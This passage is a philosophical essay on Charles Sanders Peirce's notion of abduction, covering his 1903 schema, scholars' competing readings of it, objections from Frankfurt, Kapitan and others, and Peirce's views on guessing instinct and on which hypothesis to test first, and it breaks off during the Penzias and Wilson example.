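# Peirce's Abduction: Generating Hypotheses or Evaluating Them?

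## Peirce's three kinds of inference and the competing readings of abduction

Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), an American philosopher, logician and working scientist, used the name "abduction" for inference from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. He counted it as a third basic kind of reasoning, alongside deduction and induction, and revised his account of it for some fifty years. Scholars still disagree about what abduction includes. Some hold that it means forming a new explanation. Others hold that it means judging explanations already at hand, to decide which one to test first or which one to believe. A few hold that it includes both forming hypotheses and choosing one to test.

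In 1965 the philosopher Gilbert Harman coined the phrase "inference to the best explanation" (IBE) for concluding that a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than any rival. He noted that others had called roughly this inference "abduction". Many writers in philosophy, argumentation theory and artificial intelligence have since treated the two as the same. Yu and Zenker (2017), in *Peirce Knew Why Abduction Isn’t IBE*, argue that these writers misread Peirce.

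The competing readings stem partly from Peirce's own texts. Igor Douven, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, records a common complaint that no coherent picture emerges from them. Peirce changed his mind about abduction, and he also called it "hypothesis", "retroduction" and "presumption". Scholars mostly cite him from the *Collected Papers of Charles Sanders Peirce* (CP) by volume and paragraph, so CP 5.189 means paragraph 189 of volume 5.

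### Beans, a governor and some fossils

In *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis* (*Popular Science Monthly*, August 1878), Peirce explained the three kinds of inference with a bag of beans. Each inference uses the same three statements, called the rule, the case and the result, and differs only in which one is the conclusion. The rule describes the whole bag, the case is that a handful of beans came from that bag, and the result gives the handful's color.

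| Inference | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rule: every bean in this bag is white. Case: this handful came out of the bag. | Result: this handful is white. |
| Induction | Case: this handful came out of the bag. Result: this handful is white. | Rule: every bean in this bag is white. |
| Hypothesis (later "abduction") | Rule: every bean in this bag is white. Result: this handful is white. | Case: this handful came out of the bag. |

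Only the deduction guarantees a true conclusion when its premises are true. In the induction, someone who doesn't know what the bag holds takes out a handful, sees that it is all white, and concludes that the rest is white too. By the same reasoning, if two thirds of the handful are white, then about two thirds of the bag probably are. For the hypothesis, Peirce imagined walking into a room with several bags of different beans and a handful of white ones on the table. After some searching he finds a bag that holds only white beans and infers, as "a fair guess", that the handful came from there, though somebody could have brought the beans in from the kitchen.

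Induction and hypothesis both go beyond their premises, so Peirce needed another way to tell them apart. He wrote that in induction we extend what we have observed to similar things we haven't examined, whereas in hypothesis we infer a different kind of fact, often one we could not observe directly. He gave the example of an anonymous note on a torn piece of paper. Investigators search a desk to which only the suspect has had access and find a scrap whose torn edge fits the note exactly. Induction alone would let them conclude that the two edges also match in finer irregularities that nobody has checked. The conclusion that the suspect wrote the note is a hypothesis, and Peirce called it the bolder and more dangerous step.

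Two more of his examples recur throughout the later literature. In one, Peirce landed at a seaport in a Turkish province and met a man on horseback, with four horsemen around him holding a canopy over his head. Peirce could think of no one but the governor of the province who would receive such an honor, so he inferred that this was the governor. In the other, fossils that look like the remains of fish are found far inland, and we explain them by supposing that the sea once covered the land.

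Neither story compares rival hypotheses, as Yu and Zenker point out. Peirce does not consider that a typhoon might have thrown the fish inland, or that birds of prey might have left the remains behind. The omission matters because Douglas Walton, an argumentation theorist, had presented both stories as instances of IBE. Walton's own scheme for abduction requires that no alternative explanation offered so far be as satisfactory as the chosen one. The governor story meets that condition, but only because Peirce had no alternative in mind, so it is a poor model of choosing the best explanation. In Walton's favor, Peirce wrote in the same article that we adopt a hypothesis partly because the contrary hypothesis would probably have led to different observations. But this contrasts a hypothesis only with its own denial, which is much less than ranking several explanations by merit.

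In 1878, Peirce thought that inference by hypothesis usually justified little belief. He called it a weak kind of argument that often leaves us only surmising. But he also thought it differed only in degree from the inference by which we trust our memory of yesterday, so a person could come to believe the conclusion of a hypothesis on the strength of the argument.

### From a form of argument to a stage of inquiry

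The bean example belongs to what scholars call Peirce's early theory. In the 1860s he had matched each kind of inference to one of the figures of the syllogism, the arrangements of premises that logicians had studied since Aristotle. *Peirce on the Justification of Abduction* (Bellucci and Pietarinen, 2020) reconstructs an example in this style. An animal has horns, a beard and cloven hooves, and it chews the cud; goats have all these features; so the animal is a goat. The conclusion can be false, since a Siberian ibex has all these features too. By 1867 Peirce was including the word "probably" in the conclusions of such arguments.

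Paavola (2004), in *Abduction through Grammar, Critic, and Methodeutic*, describes this early theory as evidential, meaning that it concerns how strongly the premises support the conclusion. It did not address where the hypothesis came from. The syllogism could not have shown the hypothesis's origin either, because "goat" already appears in one of the premises, just as the bag does in the bean example.

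In the later theory, which K. T. Fann's standard 1970 monograph on the subject dates from 1890, the three kinds of inference are also three stages of a scientific inquiry. Abduction comes first and supplies a hypothesis. Deduction then works out what else would have to be true if the hypothesis were, and induction checks those predictions against experience. In the fossil example, abduction would end at the supposition of an ancient sea. Deduction would yield the prediction that the surrounding rock should hold shells and marine sediment, and induction would test this by looking. In *Lowell Lecture VII* (1903), Peirce described induction as merely appraising a theory that someone has already proposed, and said that abduction "alone brings forth all new conceptions". In a draft of *A Neglected Argument* (1908), he wrote that "Deduction Explicates; Induction evaluates".

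That last phrase counts against reading abduction as a judgment of truth, because Peirce there assigns evaluation to induction. It also shows how much his view had changed. In 1878 he had listed rules for making a hypothesis lead to a probable result: state it as a question before making the observations that will test it, don't choose only predictions it is known to get right, and record failures as honestly as successes. He later treated these as rules for induction.

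Peirce later thought his early account was wrong. *Beware of Syllogism* (2004) quotes his 1902 remarks (CP 2.102) on his 1883 essay on probable inference. He wrote that his "capital error" was not seeing that the reasoning he had analyzed there could not be the reasoning by which we come to adopt a hypothesis. He said he had been too absorbed in syllogistic forms, which he had treated as more fundamental than they are, and had therefore mixed two different kinds of reasoning in his idea of abduction.

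Peirce did not quite reject his earlier beans example. In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903) he said that several early papers, including the one of August 1878, had correctly distinguished the three inferences. He explained that the confusion came in 1883, when he was so preoccupied with induction that he mistook abduction for a variety of it. He had dropped the syllogistic definition from his introductory teaching because it conveyed little to anyone who had not studied the syllogism deeply. On other occasions he was harder on himself. Paavola cites a letter of about 1910 in which Peirce extended the charge of confusion to his writings before the turn of the century in general. He reclassified the old inferences as "abductive inductions" or something similar, without calling them invalid, and kept the name "abduction" for a weaker step that merely suggests that something may be so.

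Peirce's earlier and later theories also overlap. Paavola finds that Peirce was already saying in 1865 that inquiry must start from hypotheses, with the example of a baby turning its fingers before its eyes, and was still defining abduction around 1905 as the inference of a syllogism's minor premise. Paavola sees a clearer sign of the later theory in the guessing instinct, or "insight", which Peirce made the root of abduction only in his later work. Scholars can therefore find support from both before and after 1890 for either reading of abduction, as evidence for a conclusion or as a source of ideas. Most of the current dispute concerns the later theory.

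### Four readings

The usual classification of the competing readings of abduction comes from Daniel McKaughan's 2008 article *From Ugly Duckling to Swan*, which distinguishes three. Mohammadian's *Beyond the Instinct-Inference Dichotomy* reports these three and defends a fourth.

On the **generative reading**, abduction is the forming of explanatory hypotheses. Peirce's best-known definition most plainly supports this reading: "Abduction is the process of forming an explanatory hypothesis" (CP 5.171). Mohammadian places N. R. Hanson, Jaakko Hintikka and Daniel Campos here. In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), Hanson treated Kepler's discovery that planets move in ellipses as an abduction. Yu and Zenker belong here too, since they count only generating hypotheses as abductive in Peirce's sense. The main problem for this reading is that Peirce required inference to be deliberate and self-controlled,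 but described guessing hypotheses as instinctive.

On the **pursuit reading**, abduction means choosing which existing hypotheses to test first. McKaughan favors this view, and Mohammadian also attributes it to Larry Laudan and Peter Achinstein. This reading makes abduction a deliberate procedure with rules, as Peirce's notion of inference requires, but it leaves the origin of hypotheses outside abduction.

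On the **justificatory reading**, abduction gives grounds for believing that a hypothesis is true or probable. McKaughan and Mohammadian both reject this as an account of Peirce's mature view, and most who hold it equate abduction with inference to the best explanation (IBE). Ian Hacking, for example, wrote in 1983 that Peirce had called IBE "the method of hypothesis, or abduction", and on Hacking's version of IBE one should conclude that the explanation is probably right. The pattern that Josephson and Josephson published in 1994, in their work on artificial intelligence, also concludes that a hypothesis is "probably true". Walton's scheme concludes only that an explanation is plausible as a hypothesis. Jiang (2024) still defends the identification with IBE in *The relation of Peirce’s abduction to inference to the best explanation*, maintaining that Peirce himself put forward IBE, but also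 describes abduction as reasoning that generates explanations.

On the **unified reading**, which is Mohammadian's own, abduction has two phases, in which a person first forms a few hypotheses and then orders them for testing. Mohammadian names as forerunners C. F. Delaney, who wrote of two "moments" of abduction, and William McAuliffe, for whom abduction "generates and chooses hypotheses to test". For McAuliffe, this choice has nothing to do with belief, and he denies that Peirce's abduction is even an ancestor of inference to the best explanation (IBE).

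Abduction evaluates hypotheses on both the pursuit and justificatory readings, but for different purposes. On the pursuit reading, the aim is to decide which hypothesis to test first, while on the justificatory reading it is to decide which to believe. Suppose that someone who finds the fossil fish thinks of two explanations, an ancient sea and birds that dropped their catch. She may find the sea far more likely and still investigate the birds first, because an afternoon's digging will show whether the remains lie only on the surface. Showing that Peirce's abduction involves comparing hypotheses therefore does not settle which purpose the comparison serves, and much of the literature on abduction and IBE gets this wrong.

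Peirce's later statements mostly treat abduction as a way to decide what to test. Abduction "commits us to nothing", he said in 1903 (CP 5.602); it only puts a hypothesis on the list of cases to try. But he allowed that evidence for a hypothesis can be a reason to test it early, while warning that likelihoods are "treacherous guides" (CP 7.220). In 1908 he also included in the first stage of inquiry a final estimate of a hypothesis's plausibility, which could range from treating it as a question worth asking to an "uncontrollable inclination to believe". These passages show that abduction was not only a matter of cost and convenience for him, but they don't support the justificatory reading, because he added in the 1908 text that this first stage gives no security and that the hypothesis must still be tested.

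Individual authors can be hard to assign to one reading. Mohammadian lists Harry Frankfurt, who wrote an influential critique in 1958, as a proponent of the pursuit reading. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frankfurt found passages in which Peirce seems to mean adopting a hypothesis for investigation, but he ultimately rejected this proposal too. It seems fairer to call him a source of the pursuit reading than a proponent of it.

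Mohammadian also assigns Tomis Kapitan to the pursuit reading, but Kapitan only partly fits it. According to the abstract of his entry in The Commens Encyclopedia (2000), abduction for Peirce includes both generating hypotheses and selecting some for further scrutiny. Generating a hypothesis is not an inference, while selecting one is a practical inference that is deductively valid when correct. Kapitan therefore agrees with the unified reading about what Peirce included in abduction, and with the pursuit reading about which part of it is an inference. He also doubts Peirce's claim to have found a third kind of reasoning, because he analyzes every inferential step as deductive or inductive.

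Paul Thagard is also hard to classify. Yu and Zenker count him in the IBE tradition, but in the passage they quote he says that Peirce's term covered both the generation and the evaluation of explanatory hypotheses. He differs from Mohammadian on the purpose of the evaluation, which for Thagard is to accept the best explanation.

### Discovery and justification

Scholars often state the dispute in terms that Peirce never used. Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, distinguished the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with theories, from the context of justification, in which they assess them. How Kepler hit on the ellipse, for example, is a separate question from whether the evidence supports it. Paavola, following Thagard, places Peirce's early theory in the context of justification and his later theory in the context of discovery. The Stanford Encyclopedia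 of Philosophy lists the same contrast as one main difference between Peirce's abduction, which belongs to discovery, and the modern notion of abduction, which belongs to justification.

Reichenbach's distinction also changed what philosophers were willing to study. Inventing a hypothesis looked like a matter for psychologists. Mohammadian argues in a companion article, *Abduction*, that philosophers of science then dropped discovery from their subject, and that this is partly why IBE, as they later developed it, differs from what Peirce described.

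Peirce had made a similar distinction without drawing that conclusion. Bellucci and Pietarinen rank him among the first to see that a complete inquiry begins by generating hypotheses and only then verifies them. They also caution that justifying a hypothesis means testing it by deduction and induction, whereas justifying abduction itself means explaining why anyone should trust this way of arriving at hypotheses. Peirce regarded the second task as a question for logic, and his answer was that the human mind has some affinity with nature and so tends to guess well. Fann objected that this argument is viciously circular, because the affinity is itself a hypothesis that only abduction could have supplied. Bellucci and Pietarinen accept that the argument is circular but deny that the circle is vicious, because Peirce also treated the affinity as something to test against the history of science.

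Choosing which hypotheses to test does not fit neatly into Reichenbach's scheme. It comes after someone thinks of the hypotheses and before anyone tests them, and it follows reasons that people can state and criticize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it could still count as discovery, as a filter between having ideas and testing them. Logic would then have a role in discovery, but this would not explain what is logical about having the idea, which was Frankfurt's question in 1958. Peirce thought he could answer it. In his 1903 Harvard lectures he said that abduction has a perfectly definite logical form, and he wrote it out in three lines.

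## The 1903 schema: is the hypothesis already in the premises?

In these lines C stands for a fact that needs explaining and A for the hypothesis that would explain it. Suppose a woman comes home from work and finds the clock on her oven flashing 12:00. Her reasoning fits Peirce's schema as follows:

1. "The surprising fact, C, is observed." The clock kept good time at breakfast, and now it is flashing.
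2. "But if A were true, C would be a matter of course." If the electricity had gone off during the day, a flashing clock is exactly what she would find.
3. "Hence, there is reason to suspect that A is true." She has reason to suspect a power cut.

She has not concluded that there was a power cut. John Woods points out in *Abduction and Inference to the Best Explanation* that the schema does not license concluding A itself. He also notes that the link between A and C is subjunctive, so she can accept the second line without believing that the power went off.

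For Peirce, abduction usually starts from a surprising fact, but Paavola (2006), in *On the Origin of Ideas*, thinks it can also start from an unsurprising one. Another murder may not surprise the police in a neighborhood that has had many, but they still form hypotheses about who committed it.

The schema is also more general than the syllogism in the bean example, because A and C can be statements of any kind and don't have to be parts of a syllogism. The bean example still fits the schema, since the handful's white color would be a matter of course if it had come out of this bag.

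### What Peirce conceded

Peirce introduced the schema in a passage headed *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments* in the *Collected Papers*. There he described abduction as "the operation of adopting an explanatory hypothesis". Eighteen paragraphs earlier, in the definition that best supports the generative reading, he had written "forming" instead of "adopting". He said logicians had long recognized that nobody may admit a hypothesis, even as a hypothesis, without supposing that it would account for at least some of the facts. The schema turns this condition into an argument. He then concluded that nobody can infer A by abduction "until its entire content is already present in the premiss", a conclusion that later critics used against him.

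This consequence suited Peirce, who was defending the view that all our conceptions ultimately come from perception and so wanted abduction to add no wholly new content. Yet in the same year he told his Lowell audience that all new conceptions come from abduction alone. The two claims are compatible only if a new conception can be a new arrangement of familiar parts.

Peirce relied on that idea when he answered the objection that, on his account, every hypothesis, however fantastic, must have come whole from experience. He replied that reasoning can join separate perceptions and then rearrange the result. In his fossil example, nobody had seen a sea covering that stretch of country, but people had seen both seas and dry land.

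He took more seriously the objection that we accept many conditional statements whose "if" part we have never perceived, which leaves unexplained where that part comes from. Peirce answered that its content must lie piece by piece in earlier premises and ultimately comes "from the uncontrolled part of the mind", since any chain of deliberate steps has to start somewhere. Self-control, which for him separates reasoning from perception, can only hold something back and "originates nothing". On this account, someone who adopts a hypothesis by the schema approves an idea she got in some other way.

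### Frankfurt's two objections

Peirce claimed that abduction introduces new ideas into science, and that it belongs to logic because it has the form above. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harry Frankfurt objected in *Peirce's Notion of Abduction* (1958) that an inference of this form does not lead anyone to a new idea. A occurs in the second premise, so the reasoner must have thought of A before she draws the conclusion. The woman in the kitchen cannot judge that a power cut would account for the flashing until she has thought of a power cut.

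Frankfurt then asked whether the schema might instead describe how people choose hypotheses to investigate. But Peirce accepted that infinitely many hypotheses may account for a given fact. If accounting for the fact is enough for adoption, they all pass, and the schema selects nothing. Such hypotheses are easy to construct if accounting for a fact only means entailing it, because combining C with any other statement gives a hypothesis that entails C. For example, "The clock is flashing and it rained in Lisbon in 1850" entails that the clock is flashing.

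According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this is why Frankfurt rejected the pursuit reading. The argument shows that the schema is a poor criterion for choosing what to test, but Peirce could still have meant abduction to be that choice and stated too weak a criterion for it.

### Where A comes from

Douglas Anderson answered the objection about novelty in 1986. He argued that the A in the second premise is the same as the A in the conclusion, so the reasoner can arrive at both at once. In his view, A comes first logically without coming first in time. This plausibly describes what often happens. The thought of a power cut and the thought that it would explain the clock may well strike the woman together. Peirce's text also gives Anderson some support, because Peirce held that when an inference first occurs to us, we must already think of it as an inference.

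But Anderson shows only that A need not come earlier. As Mohammadian notes, A may still have come earlier, in which case abduction did not produce it. Suppose a neighbor tells the woman that there may have been a power cut, and she then goes inside and finds the clock flashing. She can go through the same three lines without having formed the hypothesis herself. The schema describes her reasoning as well as it describes that of someone who thought of the power cut on her own.

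Michael Hoffmann's 1999 objection rests on this indifference and does not depend on the timing of A. Mohammadian rightly considers it stronger than Frankfurt's. If abduction is the forming of hypotheses, its logical form should have something to do with how people form them, but the schema contains only a relation between a finished hypothesis and a fact. In Mohammadian's example, universal gravitation would explain why Newton's apple fell, but this does not show how Newton came to think of gravitation. Woods likewise observes that Peirce's account of how people arrive at hypotheses is "not schematized" in the three lines.

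Paavola accepts that abduction is weak and that the hypothesis is in the premises, but denies that this makes abduction useless for understanding discovery. In a 2004 article, drawing on Jaakko Hintikka's work on strategic rules, he argued that an inquirer keeps her goal in view, tries to anticipate what lies ahead and considers many steps together, instead of considering only one inference at a time. Similarly, knowing which chess moves are legal isn't enough to find a good one.

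The woman in the kitchen might start from her knowledge that oven clocks flash after losing current, and look for something that could have interrupted it. The hall light came on when she arrived, so the current is back. The food in the freezer is still solid, so the current wasn't off for long. By the time she thinks of a short power cut, these clues have already ruled out most of the other explanations she might have thought of.

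Paavola finds similar elements in N. R. Hanson's logic of discovery: anomalous phenomena, a decision about what type of hypothesis to look for, and the search for a pattern. Paavola counts even starting from a surprising fact as a strategy, since something must have caused the fact and finding the cause often solves the case. He does not claim that any of this is an algorithm for discovery.

Paavola's reply is effective against anyone who thinks that reasons play no part in forming hypotheses. It is less effective against Frankfurt and Hoffmann, who were objecting to the schema's three lines, because the narrowing of hypotheses takes place before the second line. Some of that narrowing is ordinary reasoning from what the woman already knows about clocks and freezers. Neither Peirce nor Hanson used the term "strategies", and Paavola acknowledges that he is developing their idea as well as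 interpreting it. He makes a good case for a generative account of abduction, but the 1903 schema does not contain one.

### Too many hypotheses

Igor Douven, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, doubts Frankfurt's argument about the number of hypotheses. He thinks nothing Frankfurt says requires a hypothesis to do more than entail a fact in order to account for it. Almost no philosopher of science now believes that entailment is enough for explanation, and the sentence about Lisbon shows why. So Douven suggests reading "a matter of course" as requiring a satisfactory explanation. Even if infinitely many hypotheses entailed the fact, only a handful might explain it satisfactorily. He leaves it to Peirce scholars to decide whether this fits Peirce's other writings.

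Douven's reading is a doubtful fit with Peirce's text. In 1901 Peirce defined an explanation as a proposition that would lead people to predict the facts, "either as necessary consequences or at least as very probable under the circumstances" (CP 7.202). This standard may exclude the Lisbon sentence, since nobody could predict the flashing from a statement that already includes it, but it requires little more than that the fact follow or become likely. In the 1903 passage, Peirce also said that a hypothesis must account for the facts and then introduced the schema with "therefore". He seems to have treated accounting for a fact and making it a matter of course as the same thing, while Douven needs them to be different.

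Even a demanding reading of the phrase leaves too many candidates. A prankster with a key who unplugged the oven for a minute would fully explain the flashing, and so would a loose wire or an electrician who came to the wrong house. Douven's proposal also moves the selection to before the inference, where Frankfurt had already located the invention of A. If the second line requires a satisfactory explanation, the woman has to judge whether the power cut is one before she can assert that line.

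### Kapitan's argument

Kapitan argues that choosing a hypothesis is the only part of abduction that is an inference, because Peirce requires inference to be a controlled process that people can hold to standards. We don't control which ideas we have, so whatever is creative in abduction must lie in the premise where the hypothesis first appears. The choice of a hypothesis, which we do control, rests on practical reasoning, that is, reasoning about what to do.

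A practical inference about the oven clock might run like this. The woman wants to know why the clock is flashing and wants to spend little effort finding out. A power cut would explain it, and she can check for one by looking at the clock radio upstairs. None of the other explanations she has thought of is as easy to check. Anyone with her aims should start with the explanation that is easiest to check. Therefore she should look at the clock radio.

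The premises establish that she should start there only if they include the rule about easy checks, and then the conclusion follows deductively. Kapitan met the same difficulty in articles of 1992 and 1997, when he tried adding premises about plausibility and economy to Peirce's schema. According to Mohammadian, Kapitan found that the schema either remained inadequate for adopting a hypothesis on trial or became a deduction.

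Peirce had resisted a similar move in 1883. Some people had supposed that induction and hypothesis are valid only because the human mind is specially adapted to the universe. Peirce objected, in a passage Paavola quotes, that this would make both deductions from a "suppressed" premise, whereas he thought them valid in themselves. A defender of abduction could answer Kapitan in the same way. Anyone can turn an induction into a deduction by adding its guiding principle as a premise, but few people conclude that induction doesn't exist.

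However, Kapitan's case is stronger for economic rules than this comparison suggests. "Check the easiest explanation first" is a claim about how to save effort. The woman can argue for it, or drop it when a mistake would be serious, so it is reasonable to count it among her premises.

Peirce's text supports Kapitan on the forming of hypotheses. While explaining how fallacies arise, Peirce considered a conclusion that contains something wholly absent from what the reasoner knew. He wrote that the step to it, "in respect to this new element, is not an inference, at all" (CP 5.192). The new element first appears as something like a perception. Peirce's remark does not cover the reasoned search that Paavola describes, which works on material the inquirer already has. Kapitan's division seems too sharp there, because an inquirer can decide where to look for an idea even though she cannot decide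 to have one.

### Testing, cost and a million dollars

The schema is no better as a statement of the pursuit reading. Peter Achinstein (1970) and Thomas Nickles (1980) pointed out that a hypothesis can satisfy the schema without being worth pursuing. Mohammadian gives the example that if someone were going to pay him a million dollars for writing his article, his writing it would be a matter of course. By the schema, there is therefore reason to suspect that someone will pay him, but that hypothesis isn't worth investigating.

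Peirce had a partial answer to this. Shortly after giving the schema, he wrote that a weak argument is still logical as long as it is not presented as stronger than it is. He could say that the three lines give a reason, though an extremely poor one, to suspect the million-dollar payment. This saves the schema as a valid form of argument, but someone with several hypotheses and limited time still needs to know which to pursue first. The schema has room for only one hypothesis, so it cannot express a comparison between them.

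Peirce discussed such comparisons at length elsewhere. In *Lowell Lecture VIII*, also from 1903, he imagined one hypothesis that takes two or three days to test and another that might take a month. He said the first should be tested first, "even if its apparent likelihood is a good deal less". He also required every hypothesis to make verifiable predictions, and would admit one without them only as "a mere convenient vehicle of thought". In 1901 he had written of preferring one hypothesis to others "which would equally explain the fact" (CP 6.525). Hypotheses that explain a fact equally well also satisfy the schema equally well, so any reason for preferring one must come from outside the schema.

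Defenders of the pursuit reading can rely on these texts, but they cannot also present the 1903 schema as the logical form of the choice they describe, because the schema leaves out everything that decides that choice.

### How much the schema can decide

A hypothesis must meet the schema's condition to be a candidate at all. A person can apply this condition only after someone has thought of the hypothesis, but need not have compared it with any others. So the schema alone doesn't establish whether the generative or the pursuit reading is correct. Peirce's word "adopting" and his remark that self-control originates nothing give some support to the pursuit reading, but both come from the text around the schema.

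The schema gives less support to the justificatory reading. Its three lines contain no rival hypotheses, and they conclude that there is reason to suspect the hypothesis is true. Mohammadian obscures this in explaining Hoffmann's objection, where he has the schema conclude that gravitation is "probably true". A defender of the justificatory reading could quote Peirce's remark that an abductive conclusion is not necessarily at the weakest grade of surmise, and that our ordinary assertions are "problematic judgments of a high grade of hopefulness". Abduction can therefore yield more than a faint suspicion. But the power cut and the million-dollar payment both fit the schema, so the suspicion of a power cut must be much stronger because of something else the woman knows.

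Mohammadian gives the schema very little weight and is prepared to discard it in defending the unified reading. He says that Peirce gave it once, in 1903, and never mentioned it again. He also cites a 1910 letter to Paul Carus in which Peirce complained that logicians had failed to recognize abduction as inference because their conception of inference was "so narrow and formalistic". Bellucci and Pietarinen, by contrast, write that the problem of abduction's logical form was central to Peirce.

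The later texts don't support Mohammadian's claim that Peirce had given up on a logical form. In the 1910 letter, Peirce criticized the assumption that an inference must start from already formulated judgments. He could reject that assumption and still think abduction has a logical form. In 1908, in a passage Paavola quotes, he still assigned a "characteristic formula of reasoning" to the first stage of inquiry. He described it as reasoning "from consequent to antecedent", which is the direction of the 1903 schema, from C back to A.

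The same 1908 passage also shows why we cannot tell from the schema what abduction includes. Peirce included in that first stage much that the schema leaves out, such as the search for relevant circumstances, "the bursting out of the startling conjecture" and the final estimate of its plausibility.

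## The physicist's guesses: how Peirce joined guessing to choosing what to test

One paragraph after defining abduction as the forming of an explanatory hypothesis, Peirce imagined a physicist who comes across something new in his laboratory (CP 5.172). For all the physicist knows, Peirce wrote, the cause might involve the planets, or a magic word that the dowager empress of China happened to pronounce at the same time a year ago. Peirce said that one could make "trillions of trillions of hypotheses", only one of them true, yet the physicist "hits pretty nearly on the correct hypothesis" after a dozen guesses at most.

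A dozen random guesses among a trillion trillion hypotheses would almost certainly miss the true one. Even a dozen well-chosen yes-or-no tests can distinguish at most 4,096 hypotheses, so the physicist must have left out nearly all the others before he tested anything.

In *Peircean abduction*, Paavola (2005) quotes a 1901 version of the example (CP 7.220). There Peirce concluded that science could not have advanced if such wild ideas were as likely to be true as sensible ones. He supposed that the human mind has some tendency to guess right, a faculty he called "insight" in 1903.

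### What insight does

Mohammadian distinguishes two roles that Peirce gave to insight, inventing hypotheses and keeping wild ones from coming up. The physicist needs insight to come up with any hypotheses at all, and he also needs it to keep him from thinking of the empress as readily as of a loose wire.

Peirce said that insight is wrong more often than right, but "strong enough not to be overwhelmingly more often wrong than right" (CP 5.173). That is accurate enough for someone who can test a dozen guesses, but it doesn't justify believing the first one.

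One of Peirce's arguments for insight was evolutionary. A newly hatched chick does not go through every possible theory before pecking at something and eating it, and Peirce saw no reason to deny that people have a similar gift (CP 5.591). Mohammadian supports the argument with the example of early humans, who would not have survived long if they had needed to test ideas such as hunting mammoths with their bare hands.

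The same argument implies that insight is limited. It should work best on what mattered for survival, which Peirce took to be the behavior of ordinary objects and of other people. In 1898 he said that as we go further below the surface of nature, instinct "ceases to give any decided answers" (CP 7.508). Physicists of his day pictured molecules as something like tiny billiard balls, and he thought they had already learned nearly everything they could from such comparisons.

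Peirce also told a story about how someone stole his overcoat and a valuable watch on a boat trip. He lined up the waiters and talked briefly with each, but noticed nothing that gave the thief away. He then told himself that he had to name someone anyway. When he turned back toward them, he was suddenly certain which man it was, and he turned out to be right.

Peirce suspected that he had picked up signs without being aware of them. He had found something similar in experiments with Joseph Jastrow in the 1880s, in which people detected changes of pressure on their fingertips more often than they would have by chance, even when they were not conscious of any change. But one lucky guess about a waiter is poor evidence for a faculty of discovering laws of nature. The story also illustrates only half of what Peirce claimed insight could do, because the suspects were standing in front of him and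 he only had to pick a hypothesis, not invent one.

Paavola finds the basic argument for a guessing instinct weak. It shows that people must have some way of finding good hypotheses that beats chance, but an instinct is only one possible explanation, and a rather vague one. The physicist's training could also explain his guesses, since he has learned that conjunctions of the planets don't disturb laboratory instruments and has seen plenty of faulty equipment. But training doesn't explain how anyone first learned such things, so it doesn't fully answer Peirce's argument. Peirce also used "instinct" broadly enough to include habits from early training (CP 2.170), which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

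### Can a guess be an inference?

Insight creates a problem, independent of the 1903 schema, for the generative reading. Peirce held that reasoning "is essentially deliberate and self-controlled" (CP 5.108). Instinct is neither, and he said that an inquirer "cannot give any exact reason for his best guesses" (CP 5.173). So if abduction is only instinctive guessing, it is not an inference, but Peirce insisted that it was. Mohammadian considers this objection fatal to the generative reading, although he rejects the objections based on the schema.

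In 1901 Peirce admitted that a beginner in logic "may well be surprised at my calling a guess an inference". He replied that one could as easily define inference to exclude abduction as to include it, but that logicians had to classify it somewhere and there was no other good class for it. This reply gives no reason to think that guessing has anything in common with deduction and induction. R. B. Braithwaite concluded in 1934 that Peirce differed from other logicians only in his choice of words, because he applied the word "reasoning" to an act of insight.

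Paavola answers the objection by separating two processes that Peirce conflated in his later writings. Both start from slight clues and end with a hypothesis that is only a suggestion. In abductive inference, a person can state the clues and explain how the hypothesis would account for them, whereas in abductive instinct she cannot. Peirce gave an example of such instinct in 1895, in which a stranger seems dishonest because of signs too slight for us to identify. Someone who noticed that the dates the stranger gave were inconsistent, and explained this by his dishonesty, would be making an inference.

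This removes the contradiction, since only the conscious process has to count as reasoning. But Paavola acknowledges that he departs from Peirce's later view, on which instinct and reason "shade into one another by imperceptible gradations". His division is better as a proposal for developing the theory of abduction than as an account of what Peirce meant. It also explains only part of the physicist's success, because some of the physicist's dozen guesses may come from clues he could not state.

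Mohammadian treats guessing as part of the inference. According to Peirce in 1893, an inference has three steps: the reasoner brings the premises together, observes what follows from them, and accepts the conclusion. In the deduction about the beans, someone who puts the two premises together cannot help seeing that the handful is white. She doesn't control that step, yet nobody denies that deduction is an inference. In 1898 Peirce described abduction in much the same way (CP 5.581). The inquirer brings together separate facts about the subject, and then an "irresistible" hypothesis comes to her, which she must admit at least for the time being.

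This is the better answer as a reading of Peirce, because it relies on what he said about inference in general. But the comparison with deduction is limited. When the woman reviews what she knows about the beans, she finds that it guarantees what she saw, whereas the physicist reviewing his guess finds only that it would explain the phenomenon. The empress's magic word would explain it too, if magic words worked. The physicist does control how he treats the guess afterwards.

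Mohammadian accepts that generating hypotheses is not an inference by itself. His answer therefore depends on showing that abduction also has a deliberate phase, which he finds in the ranking of hypotheses for testing. The 1898 passage doesn't help him, because Peirce described a single hypothesis that forces itself on the inquirer and did not mention ranking several.

### Which hypothesis to test first

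Peirce gave detailed advice on ranking hypotheses in 1901 (CP 7.219–7.232). He wanted inquirers to economize on time, thought and energy as well as money. He gave his reason in another text from that year, excerpted as *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses* (2013). Disproving a single hypothesis can take the whole working lives of several able people, and there may be a great many hypotheses about which we know next to nothing (CP 6.530).

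The cost of a test was one of Peirce's most important considerations. He also favored hypotheses that people can test and understand, that agree with well-established beliefs, and that cover a wide range of facts. He distinguished two ways a hypothesis can be simple. It has "simplicity" if the human mind grasps it easily and finds it reasonable, which a person can judge without looking at any other hypothesis. It has "incomplexity" only in comparison with its rivals. He also laid down six rules for ranking hypotheses, so an inquirer can rank them deliberately and defend the result.

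Mohammadian illustrates the advice with the radio astronomers Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson. In 1964 and 1965 they were using a horn-shaped antenna to study radio waves from the center of our galaxy. Even when they pointed it at dark sky, they picked up noise equivalent to a source about four degrees above absolute zero. They turned the antenna toward nearby New York City and found that the city was too weak a source. They evicted pigeons that had nested in the horn and washed away the droppings, which made no significant difference. They also considered a recent nuclear test near Hawaii, but the energy left over from it was gradually declining, while the noise stayed about the same over a long period of observation. After correcting for all these factors, they still had about 3.5 degrees of noise.

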